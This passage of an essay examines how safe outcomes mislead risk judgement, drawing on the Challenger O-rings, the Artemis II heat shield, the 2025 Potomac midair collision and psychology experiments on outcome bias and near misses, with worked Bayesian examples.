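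On this view, reruns from far enough back contain different people altogether. A rerun from 1850 has no Kennedy, Khrushchev or Petrov, so it makes little sense to ask whether the crisis would have ended peacefully. The question does make sense for a rerun from the morning of 27 October, because the same people are in it.

Larger patterns can survive this scrambling. The essay argues that somebody else would have discovered relativity if Einstein hadn't, but that nobody else would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. A commenter on the essay describes some outcomes as attractors, meaning that many starting points lead to them. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but one balanced on a ridge between two bowls may end up in either.

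Shah's unknown filter would be an attractor of this kind. The historian John Lewis Gaddis looked for something similar in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, which traces the absence of war between the superpowers to lasting conditions such as nuclear deterrence and the satellites that let each side watch the other. If he is right, different leaders in different crises would usually have kept the peace too. Lebow (2009), by contrast, uses counterfactuals to argue that the First World War was contingent, meaning that it need not have happened. A general war, like a peace, can look inevitable once historians know all its causes.

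Another commenter on the essay points out that chance in the details doesn't prevent prediction. In blackjack, a competent player wins about 49.5% of hands. One hand is close to a coin toss, but after 100,000 hands at equal stakes the casino will be ahead about 99.9% of the time. Likewise, individual incidents can depend on luck even though the long-run danger is predictable. But a casino can lose a hand and carry on, so its small advantage accumulates. The small risks from nuclear weapons also accumulate, and there may be no recovering from a single disaster.

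An optimist can accept that some incidents were dangerous and still believe that peace is an attractor, meaning that most of the ways a bad incident could unfold lead back to peace, even after someone has made a serious mistake. The best evidence for this comes from cases in which one check failed and the next one held, as when Kennedy refused to retaliate after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Few such cases are on record, and in none of them did leaders have to respond to the use of a nuclear weapon against their forces.

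## Spacecraft and aircraft, where closeness to failure can be measured

When a machine comes back, engineers can often measure its *margin*, which is how far it was from failing. Nobody can do this for the Cuban missile crisis. Engineers can measure how deeply hot gas has eaten into a seal or how much of a heat shield has broken off, and radar can record how far apart two aircraft were when they passed. If one rocket returns with an untouched seal and another with a seal that has almost burned through, both flights count as successes, but the second should worry us much more.

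### The eroded seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas leaked out. NASA had recovered the boosters from earlier flights, so it already knew that gas sometimes eroded the rings or blew past them.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised what officials had concluded from this damage. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep. Officials therefore concluded that the seals had "a safety factor of three".

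Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term. An engineer may design a bridge to carry three times the load she expects, which allows for heavier traffic and hidden flaws in the steel. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, she can't say the bridge is still three times as strong as it needs to be. The design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The rings were not supposed to erode either, so any erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way its designers had not predicted.

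The measured margin was real, since two-thirds of the radius was left, but the officials were wrong to assume that the next flight would have a similar margin. Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody understood why. NASA had a formula for predicting it, based on a curve fitted to data on a similar material, but some of the data points were double or half the curve's value.

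We can see how much this matters by supposing that gas typically erodes a third of a ring's radius, and that in about two-thirds of rings the erosion is within a certain factor of that depth. A ring fails if the erosion is three times as deep as usual. The table gives the chance of failure if the depths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| About two-thirds of rings are within | Chance that a ring fails |
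|---|---|
| a factor of 1.2 of the typical depth | about 1 in a billion |
| a factor of 1.5 | about 1 in 300 |
| a factor of 2 | about 1 in 18 |

These distributions are invented, and all three rows have the same typical margin. A margin of three could mean that the seals were extremely safe or that they would soon fail, depending on how much the erosion varied. Past variation is also a poor guide if conditions change, and NASA launched Challenger on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle. Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where "the fact that the first shot got off safely is little comfort".

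### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The safe flights could not show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was right. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance that the first 24 would all return was about 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', so those flights favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Outcomes alone gave no strong evidence either way until seven people had died.

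Other evidence was available much earlier. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might reduce it to slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that those figures came from unmanned rockets. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

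He also argued that near failures could help in choosing between the estimates. A vehicle with a 1 in 100,000 risk should have long runs of uneventful flights, whereas a much riskier one should show problems, such as the eroded seals, long before a fatal accident.

The shuttle's main engines had failed often enough to count, with about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on the ground. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Engineers at the manufacturer put the risk from the engines at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again put it at 1 in 100,000.

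The shuttle had flown 135 missions and lost two crews when NASA retired it in 2011. That is a loss rate of about 1 in 68, slightly worse than the engineers' estimate.

### How people get used to damage

According to Feynman, NASA's reviewers applied their preflight criteria with "gradually decreasing strictness". They repeatedly accepted known weaknesses because earlier flights had survived them.

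His most detailed example is the turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. The original rule, which followed the practice of the aviation regulator, the FAA, required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to use the engine. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. When NASA found cracked blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds. This removed the safety factor of two, and the cracks might have started soon after 1,100 seconds, when the last inspection had found none. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition by which no engine had ever failed.

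Feynman conceded that the new definition might be safe. If cracks always grow slowly, inspectors will find them before a blade breaks. Three engines had also run for a long time with a few cracked blades without any blade breaking. But he doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast the cracks grew to rely on this.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance". In her account, it does not require anyone to break rules or knowingly gamble with lives. People accept a small departure from the design, the flight goes well, and that amount of damage becomes part of what they expect. The next review then starts from a lower standard. (Psychologists have also looked for this tendency in laboratory studies of near misses.)

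It is reasonable to treat a damaged flight's safe return as some evidence that damage of that size is survivable. The reviewers were wrong to count that evidence while forgetting that the damage was also evidence about the design. If they had expected no erosion and then found some, they should have become less confident that they understood the joint, even though the flight returned safely.

Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA had similarly come to treat foam damage mainly as a maintenance problem. Insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external tank and hit the vehicle on many earlier flights, all of which returned safely. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* recounts that on Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam broke through the heat protection and the shuttle came apart during re-entry, killing seven astronauts. The earlier flights had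 shown that foam often came off, but their safe landings were little evidence of what a larger piece would do if it hit a weaker spot.

### The heat shield of Artemis II

In 2022 another NASA spacecraft, the uncrewed Orion capsule that flew around the Moon on Artemis I, returned safely but damaged. Its heat shield consisted of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away gradually as it absorbs heat. Instead, NASA's Inspector General found more than 100 places where the charred layer had cracked and broken off in fragments, as quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that some of the holes were more than an inch deep. Officials said that a crew would have been unharmed.

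NASA delayed the next mission and spent more than a year looking for the cause of the damage, rather than taking the safe return as proof that the shield was sound. *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right* (Gioino, 2026) describes the explanation NASA's engineers reached. Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which has to escape through the charred outer layer. On Artemis I, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, climbed briefly and then descended again, a manoeuvre called a skip entry. During the climb the outer layer hardened, trapping gas underneath. On the second descent the pressure broke pieces off the shield.

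By then NASA had already fitted a shield of the same design to the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts. Gioino reports that this shield was even less permeable than the first, so gas was more likely to get trapped. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by more than a year. NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper path back to Earth. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) reports that the new path was meant to reduce the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. It also reduced the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left the crew less able to avoid bad weather.

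Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster, was one of the most outspoken critics. He said that NASA did not fully understand why the shield had cracked, and that flying people on the new path amounted to "playing Russian roulette". He wanted NASA to test the path without a crew first. Ed Pope, an expert on heat shields, told Scientific American that the risk that the shield would fail was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He still expected the mission to succeed, because he didn't think the risk was above 50%.

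The four astronauts splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Gioino describes NASA's decision to fly under the heading "It paid off", which is true of the result but says little about the odds. A safe landing had a probability of 0.80 if the risk of failure was 1 in 5, and 0.98 if it was 1 in 50. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is only

$$\frac{0.98}{0.80} \approx 1.2$$

Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%, and her overall estimate of the risk should fall from 11% to about 10%. So the landing did not refute Pope, who had predicted it.

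### What the shield looked like afterwards

The condition of the shield is much better evidence. In its first assessment after the landing, NASA reported that far less charred material had broken off than on Artemis I, and in smaller pieces. This matched its ground tests after the earlier flight. A fuller analysis, published on 15 October, confirmed that the shield had performed as expected (NASA, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026), the agency found nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Marín adds that the capsule lacked the wear that Artemis I had suffered around the bolts joining it to the rest of the spacecraft.

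NASA had predicted this improvement before the flight and relied on it to keep the four astronauts safe. If NASA's explanation was wrong and the new path made no difference, the second shield should have lost char in about as many places as the first. It might have lost more, because it was less permeable.

Suppose a large reduction in char loss had an 80% chance if NASA's explanation was right, and a 5% chance if the critics were right that nobody really understood the cracking. Both figures are invented. The char-loss count then favours NASA's explanation by 16 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 for the landing.

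Suppose the risk of shield failure was 1 in 50 if NASA was right about the cause and 1 in 5 if it was wrong, and an observer began by thinking NASA was equally likely to be right or wrong.

| What the observer knows | Confidence in NASA's explanation | Estimated risk of shield failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the flight | 50% | 11% |
| The crew landed safely | 55% | 10% |
| They landed, and char loss was far lower | 95% | 2.9% |

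The final estimate is of the risk the flight carried beforehand, and also of the risk of repeating it with an identical shield on the same path. It is lower than 10% because the observer learned how the shield behaves, not because the crew survived. If the capsule had landed safely with 200 holes in its shield, the observer should have become much more worried, even though the outcome was just as good.

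The figure of 16 is open to dispute. The places weren't independent trials, because one re-entry exposed all 186 blocks to the same sequence of heating. NASA had only two flights to compare, and some unknown difference between them could have affected all the blocks together. Treating the places as independent would wrongly give a much larger figure, since the chance of finding nine or fewer when expecting 103 would then be less than one in a trillion trillion.

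### What the analysis leaves open

The count supports NASA's claim that changing the path reduced the cracking. It doesn't fully establish why, because the new path changed the length of exposure, the pattern of heating and the climb between the two descents all at once. Other explanations based on any of these changes would have predicted a similar improvement. NASA's ground tests are some evidence that trapped gas was the cause, and a later flight with a more permeable shield should provide more.

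The number of holes also doesn't directly measure how close the shield came to failing. Artemis I had 103 places with char loss, yet its capsule came through safely, so a reduction to nine doesn't mean that the risk to the crew fell by the same proportion. Engineers also need to know how much sound material remained where the damage was deepest. According to EconoTimes, NASA began taking samples and internal X-ray scans in August and is still comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to see how much material wore away. Those results will give a better measure of the margin.

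Paul Hill, a member of NASA's independent safety panel, called the condition of the shield "highly satisfying". Hill is not a neutral judge, since he had earlier chaired the review that endorsed flying with it. But that review is important for judging whether NASA was right to fly given what it knew at the time, a separate question that nothing learned after the launch can settle.

The best case for NASA comes from *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), published the day after launch, before anyone knew the result. Hill told Stahl that he went into his first meeting expecting to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but they changed his mind. His team took weeks to understand the problem, and he thought outside critics had lacked the information to do so. Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer who had worked on heat protection at NASA, was also persuaded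 and said he would fly on the mission himself. Two former astronauts who had been worried met Hill's team and NASA's engineers in January 2026, and afterwards appeared to accept the decision. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had taken part in NASA's investigation, called the risk "acceptable".

Pope's objection applies even if NASA understood the cause correctly. NASA knew that the shield carried added risk and knew how to reduce it, since it was already planning a different shield for Artemis III. It chose to fly anyway because a replacement would have taken longer. Whether that was reasonable depends on how harmful a delay would have been and how much risk to four volunteers was justified to avoid it. I can see how informed people might disagree about this if the risk was 1 in 50, but I doubt that avoiding a delay was a good enough reason to accept a risk of 1 in 5.

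The October analysis doesn't refute Camarda's objection either. An uncrewed flight on the new path could have provided the same count of nine without putting anyone in danger. NASA had good evidence from ground tests and models for its prediction, but it confirmed the prediction in flight with four people on board. Camarda could accept every result NASA has published and still think it should have flown the path without a crew first.

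### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner was about to land, and the helicopter was following a published route along the river.

In this case, the margins had been recorded for years. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), counts how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The largest count includes the two smaller ones.

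| Distance between the aircraft | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Less than 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 |
| Less than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |

Most of the 15,214 events were not alarming near misses. Controllers routinely let helicopters pass near airliners if the helicopter pilot could see the other aircraft and agreed to keep clear, and the radar data do not show when they did so. The closer encounters are harder to explain as routine. A separate analysis covering January 2018 to February 2025 found 348 encounters in which helicopters on two of the local routes came within 500 feet of an airliner.

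In the 39 months covered by the table, airliners took off or landed 944,179 times without hitting a helicopter. By the rule of three, that record alone rules out only collision rates above about one every 13 months, and even that rate would be appalling for any airport.

The distances allow a more useful, though very crude, estimate. Suppose the smallest sideways and vertical distances in the 85 events in the last row were spread evenly up to the limits of 1,500 and 200 feet. If two aircraft collide when they pass within about 100 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically, roughly one such event in 150 would be a collision. Eighty-five events in 39 months would then imply one collision about every six years. The true risk was probably lower, because pilots watch for other aircraft and take evasive action. But even one collision every 60 years at a single airport is a good reason to move a helicopter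 route, and an analyst could have worked this out while the record still showed no collisions.

As with the O-rings, the margin on the helicopter route was small compared with the normal variation in how helicopters flew it. Helicopters had to stay below 200 feet on the stretch of river where the accident happened. A helicopter flying at that height over the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, and less than that if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The charts set no limit on how far it could stray. In radar data for the 13 months before the accident, 49% of helicopter flights on the northern part of the route exceeded the height limit at least once.

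### Why nobody acted on the record

NASA's reviewers had known about the eroded seals and explained them away, but near Washington, the people who could have changed the route mostly hadn't put the evidence together. The FAA had radar data that could show close encounters and helicopters flying too high, but didn't use it to track either. The airline didn't have access to the most useful measurements. The Army didn't collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes or take part in the main programme for sharing such data. FAA officials later acknowledged that they had missed the signs.

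One automatic system for finding risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The NTSB found that these reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft can pass dangerously close without either breaking a rule, especially if the published route brings them together. There was also no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or notice a trend.

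Another measure could have reassured an analyst even though it missed the most dangerous encounters. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely. Near Washington, pilots received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked only 114th out of 257. But the equipment does not give these instructions below 900 feet, to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near the ground, and the helicopters were crossing under the approach to the runway much lower than that.

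Some people had recognised the danger. According to The Air Current, a regional jet abandoned its landing in the same place on 24 May 2013 and narrowly avoided a helicopter. Both aircraft landed safely. The incident led controllers at the airport to form a working group on helicopters, and tower staff later identified the site of the 2025 collision as a hotspot. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts but met resistance from the FAA's air traffic organisation. Price (2026) also told the safety board, in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that staff in that organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

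Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army's safety system contained no report of a near miss in the area.

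## How people judge risk after a good outcome: the experiments

NASA's managers and the officials responsible for the airspace near Washington also had to consider budgets, schedules and rules, so it is hard to tell how much the safe outcomes misled them. Psychologists can isolate that effect by describing the same decision to different people and changing only the outcome.

### Judging a decision by its result

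In the best-known case, from Baron and Hershey, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the decision on a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable").

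The operation looks like a reasonable gamble on these figures. If the man can expect another 15 years after surviving surgery, a 92% chance of survival gives him 13.8 years on average, compared with 10 without surgery. Someone who cares more about the next few years might still refuse. But the man's death should not change anyone's judgment of the decision to operate, because the 8% chance of dying was already known.

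The ratings changed anyway. The table shows the averages for this case and for a similar one about liver surgery.

| Who decided on which operation | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, heart | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, heart | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, liver | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient, liver | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Only 20 students took part, each rating 15 cases. Across seven matched pairs, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it had turned out well. The true effect was probably larger, because every student saw both versions in each pair. They gave both the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

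Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, though the outcomes had affected the ratings of all four.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including what percentage of patients died from the operation. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (*d*) higher after a success than after a failure. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the success group would rate the decision higher than a random person from the failure group 71–78% of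 the time, compared with 50% if the outcome had no effect.

Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the effect. For them *d* was 0.64, although the margin of error runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

### Why the experimenters fixed the odds

Outside the laboratory, a patient's death can be fair evidence of what the surgeon knew, for example that the patient was too frail. Baron and Hershey consider such evidence most useful when the judge has little other information, especially if decision makers have reasons to mislead the judge. They note that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

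The experimenters removed this justification by giving participants all the relevant information. The outcome of one operation also added almost nothing to what participants knew about the odds for later patients. Someone who treats the 8% as the death rate in 100 earlier operations should raise it to 8.9% after a death and lower it to 7.9% after a success. That difference of one percentage point can hardly explain the gap that Aiyer and colleagues found.

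Participants may not have believed the 8% figure, since medical risks are rarely known so precisely. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and chose the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. These differences are hard to defend, because nobody can have private information about a fair roulette wheel.

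A further experiment tested how people judge a choice when the outcome is informative. A student bets on drawing a red card, first from a mystery deck whose mix of colours nobody knows and then from an ordinary deck. A red first card makes the mystery deck a better bet, so the student should stay with it, while a black one means switching makes sense. Switching is therefore a better choice for a student who lost the first bet than for one who won it. But when participants said how willing they were to let the student bet for them, 13 became more willing after two wins and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

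All of these experiments test how people judge the quality of decisions, mostly other people's, and not how they judge the size of a risk. A participant can call the surgeon's choice bad and still believe that 8% of patients die. Baron and Hershey didn't test how people judge their own choices, so the results apply more directly to the drunk driver's friend than to the driver.

*Hindsight bias* affects judgements of probability directly, by making whatever happened seem more likely than it would have seemed beforehand. In a 1975 study that Baron and Hershey describe, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people scenarios and asked how likely various endings were. People who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The bias makes safety look as though it was always likely after a safe flight, and makes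 the warnings look obvious after an accident. In *Interpreting near misses* (2014), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman gives the example of investigators who search an exploded tank's history for near misses and usually find some, but seldom check whether the tanks that didn't explode had just as many.

### Near misses that reassure people

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss saved by luck, or a failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who had failed. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, because the near miss had also ended well.

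The paper's other experiments tested whether near misses affect later choices. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to risk damaging its wheels. The instructions included data on earlier failures, and the screens showed estimates of the wheel damage. Only one group read a paragraph about near misses, according to the captions in an appendix by Dillon and Tinsley. People who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

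Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found something similar for flood insurance. People who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy it. According to a Newswise press release, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of risk experts as well as the general public. In a second study, about evacuation, the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, and information about near misses still had a strong effect.

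The 2012 paper by Tinsley and colleagues extended the research to Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and to deep-water oil drilling, with participants of varying expertise. Participants took more risk if they understood the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur. The paper also tested a remedy for this effect and found that participants took more precautions when they saw the event as a disaster that almost happened.

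*Close encounters*, an article by Dillon for the general public, distinguishes *resilient* from *vulnerable* near misses. A near miss is resilient if people conclude from their escape that they or their surroundings can withstand the hazard, and vulnerable if they conclude that they could easily have been harmed. The same event can be either. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may remember that the city came through unharmed, or that only a late change in the weather spared it.

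A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) gave the example of being stabbed in the cheek. The reader would have lost an eye if the knife had landed two inches to one side, but it would have missed the face completely if it had landed two inches to the other.

The remedy may be weaker than "more precautions" suggests, because its effect depends on the comparison group. Sandman, summarising this research, says that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are more careful than people who hear about a resilient one, but only about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all. The "almost happened" version therefore seems to cancel the false reassurance without making people more cautious than if they had heard nothing.

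Highlighting the possible harm may also do more than change the wording. Dillon writes that a near miss which does this "adds information". Suppose one homeowner hears only that her house survived the last hurricane, while another also hears that a tree crushed the car next door. The second homeowner has learned that the storm was strong enough to bring down trees nearby, so she has good reason to worry more. To measure the effect of framing alone, researchers would have to give both groups of participants the same facts.

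### When is it a mistake to feel safer?

Tinsley and colleagues write that people who see near misses as resilient "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the participants knew about the odds and what they could have learned from the earlier escape.

Suppose homeowners read that a hurricane has a 10% chance of damaging their house, and that three earlier storms hit the house without damaging it. How much the three storms should reassure them depends on where the 10% came from. This example is invented and treats the storms as comparable.

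| What the 10% means | Risk after three storms without damage |
|---|---|
| The exact chance for this house | 10% |
| An estimate based on 100 similar cases | 9.7% |
| A rough guess, worth about 5 cases | 6.3% |
| An average of safe houses (no risk) and exposed houses (20%), in equal numbers | 6.8% |

Even if the official figure in the last row is accurate for the area as a whole, a homeowner would be right to lower it for her own house, because the house's survival suggests that it may stand on higher ground. But the risk falls only by about a third, so she should cancel her insurance only if it was barely worth buying before.

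If the earlier storms veered out to sea before they reached the house, they are no evidence of how well it would survive a direct hit. The researchers mean this kind of escape when they define a near miss as one that ended well by chance. But participants who read that a house escaped damage several times may suspect that luck had little to do with it, and in real life that suspicion would often be reasonable.

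Dillon's best evidence that people make a mistake is that a near miss changes their sense of danger more than their estimate of the probability. She believes near misses affect people's memories and, through them, how serious they expect the consequences to be, rather than how likely they think the event is. If the rover's operators still accepted the stated chance of failure, and a failure would be as bad for them as before, they had no good reason to take a bigger risk.

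There are two reasons for caution about this. First, participants who have just read that the risk is 10% may write down 10% when asked, without believing it. Second, people can also legitimately learn about consequences. If the last flood stopped at the doorstep, the homeowner has learned something about how high a flood of that size rises, even if floods remain just as likely.

Sandman thinks disagreements about near misses at work often come from different background knowledge. Safety professionals usually have a rough idea of how many near misses a dangerous practice produces for every accident. If that ratio is low and fairly constant, a rise in near misses means more accidents are likely, so the professionals are right to be alarmed. Other employees often have no idea what the ratio is. After hundreds of near misses with a tank that has never exploded, they reasonably infer, as Grilo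 does, that such near misses seldom end in disaster.

The employees can still be too reassured by this. After 300 near misses without an explosion, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the chance of an explosion per near miss. If they have 100 near misses a year, the record is still compatible with an average of one explosion a year.

A characteristic mistake among professionals is to think that an accident is "overdue" after many near misses. A roulette player who bets on 27 because it hasn't come up all night reasons the same way. A long run of near misses can show that a practice is dangerous, but if the incidents are independent, surviving the earlier ones does not make the next one more likely to be fatal.

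Sandman says that people who want a near miss to serve as a warning should prove that the practice causes accidents, and should emphasise luck and play down skill. The first part is good advice, but the second could mislead employees if skill did prevent the accident, because they need to know which precautions worked.

### People who watch the outcomes themselves

Participants in the near-miss studies mostly read about past events, whereas those in insurance experiments experience a series of outcomes and choose again after each one. This makes it easier to compare their behaviour with what the evidence justifies.

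Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, told participants the probability of a hurricane and the losses it would cause, and said that both would stay the same in every period. A period without a hurricane should therefore not have changed how they judged the danger. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) summarises two web experiments, one with 1,346 people in Florida and another with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. In the Florida experiment, 31% of participants switched at least once between having hurricane cover and going without, while the other 69% never switched. If those who switched knew the risk and believed that it was constant, it is hard to justify their changes as learning about the risk.

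Participants did better in an experiment where they could learn about the risk from past outcomes. Royal (2017), in *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, exposed people to an uncertain risk of losing income over several periods and let them buy insurance at the start of each. They weighted the outcomes they experienced roughly as Bayes' rule recommends and did not overweight the most recent ones. They also insured less often when they faced the same risk over several periods, which suggests that people may take more chances for reasons other than misreading the evidence.

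So people don't always read too much into good outcomes. Royal's participants saw a series of results and could notice how often losses occurred. Someone who reads a short account of a lucky escape has to decide how much of it was luck, and the good outcome makes that easy to misjudge.

### Evidence from storms and cockpits

Sandman says the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in South Carolina during two hurricanes in 1996. Some residents left to escape Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, in which a false alarm makes people take the next warning less seriously. The unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in what people decided when Hurricane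 Fran approached.

This suggests that an effect which is strong in a short written scenario may be small when people have better information, but it doesn't refute the laboratory results. Residents facing a real storm have new forecasts and can see what their neighbours are doing, and these may matter much more than their memory of the last storm.

Evacuation is also a difficult test, because leaving can be dangerous. Another reader commenting on Schneier's post recalled Houston's evacuation for Hurricane Rita in 2005, soon after Katrina had devastated New Orleans. The reader wrote that leaving put hundreds of thousands of people at greater risk than staying, and that some died on the way. A Houston resident who stays home next time may have learned that the roads are dangerous, without thinking hurricanes are any safer. Researchers who count only the people who stayed can't tell whether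 they were complacent or wary of the roads.

PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey on how outcome bias, hindsight bias and close calls affect pilots' decisions about weather. Most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so the findings may not apply to airline crews, who have more training and more people checking their decisions.

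Organisations could correct such errors by investigating close calls as thoroughly as accidents. In a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tinsley writes that they often don't. She attributes this partly to bad leadership and partly to more basic psychology. If managers rate a lucky colleague as highly as a competent one, as they did in the 2008 experiment, they will see little reason to investigate.

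Sandman illustrates what he calls "learned overconfidence" with the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when two nurses in Dallas caught the virus from a patient. He didn't know whether they had broken the rules for protective equipment or the rules were inadequate. But he pointed out that every nurse has seen lapses in infection control that harmed nobody, and that nurses too often conclude that such lapses usually don't matter. That may be true of the infections they normally deal with, but the same lapses are much more dangerous with Ebola.

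## From a past outcome to the next risk

The nurses' earlier lapses did no harm, but they involved infections less dangerous than Ebola. A good record carries over to the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones in whatever kept them safe. If everyone stayed safe because the infections were mild, the record doesn't show that the same lapses would be harmless with Ebola, even with the same ward, gloves and nurses.

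We need to know why a record is clean before we use it to judge the next risk. The hazard may be low, so that little would go wrong even if nobody took care. Precautions may be controlling a serious hazard. People may have had little exposure to it, or they may have been lucky.

Suppose four ferry companies have each gone ten years without losing a ship. The first made 1,000 crossings of a calm lake, where 1 crossing in 100,000 ends in disaster. The other three work in a rough strait, where a ship that sails in all weathers sinks on 1 crossing in 1,000. The second company made 1,000 crossings but cancels sailings when storms are likely, which removes 99% of the danger. The third sails in all weathers but made only ten crossings. The fourth sails in all weathers and made 1,000 crossings. The table shows how many disasters to expect in the next decade.

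| Why the record is clean | Nothing changes | The company drops its precautions | It makes 10,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard (the lake) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Effective precautions | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Little exposure | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Luck | 1 | 1 | 10 |

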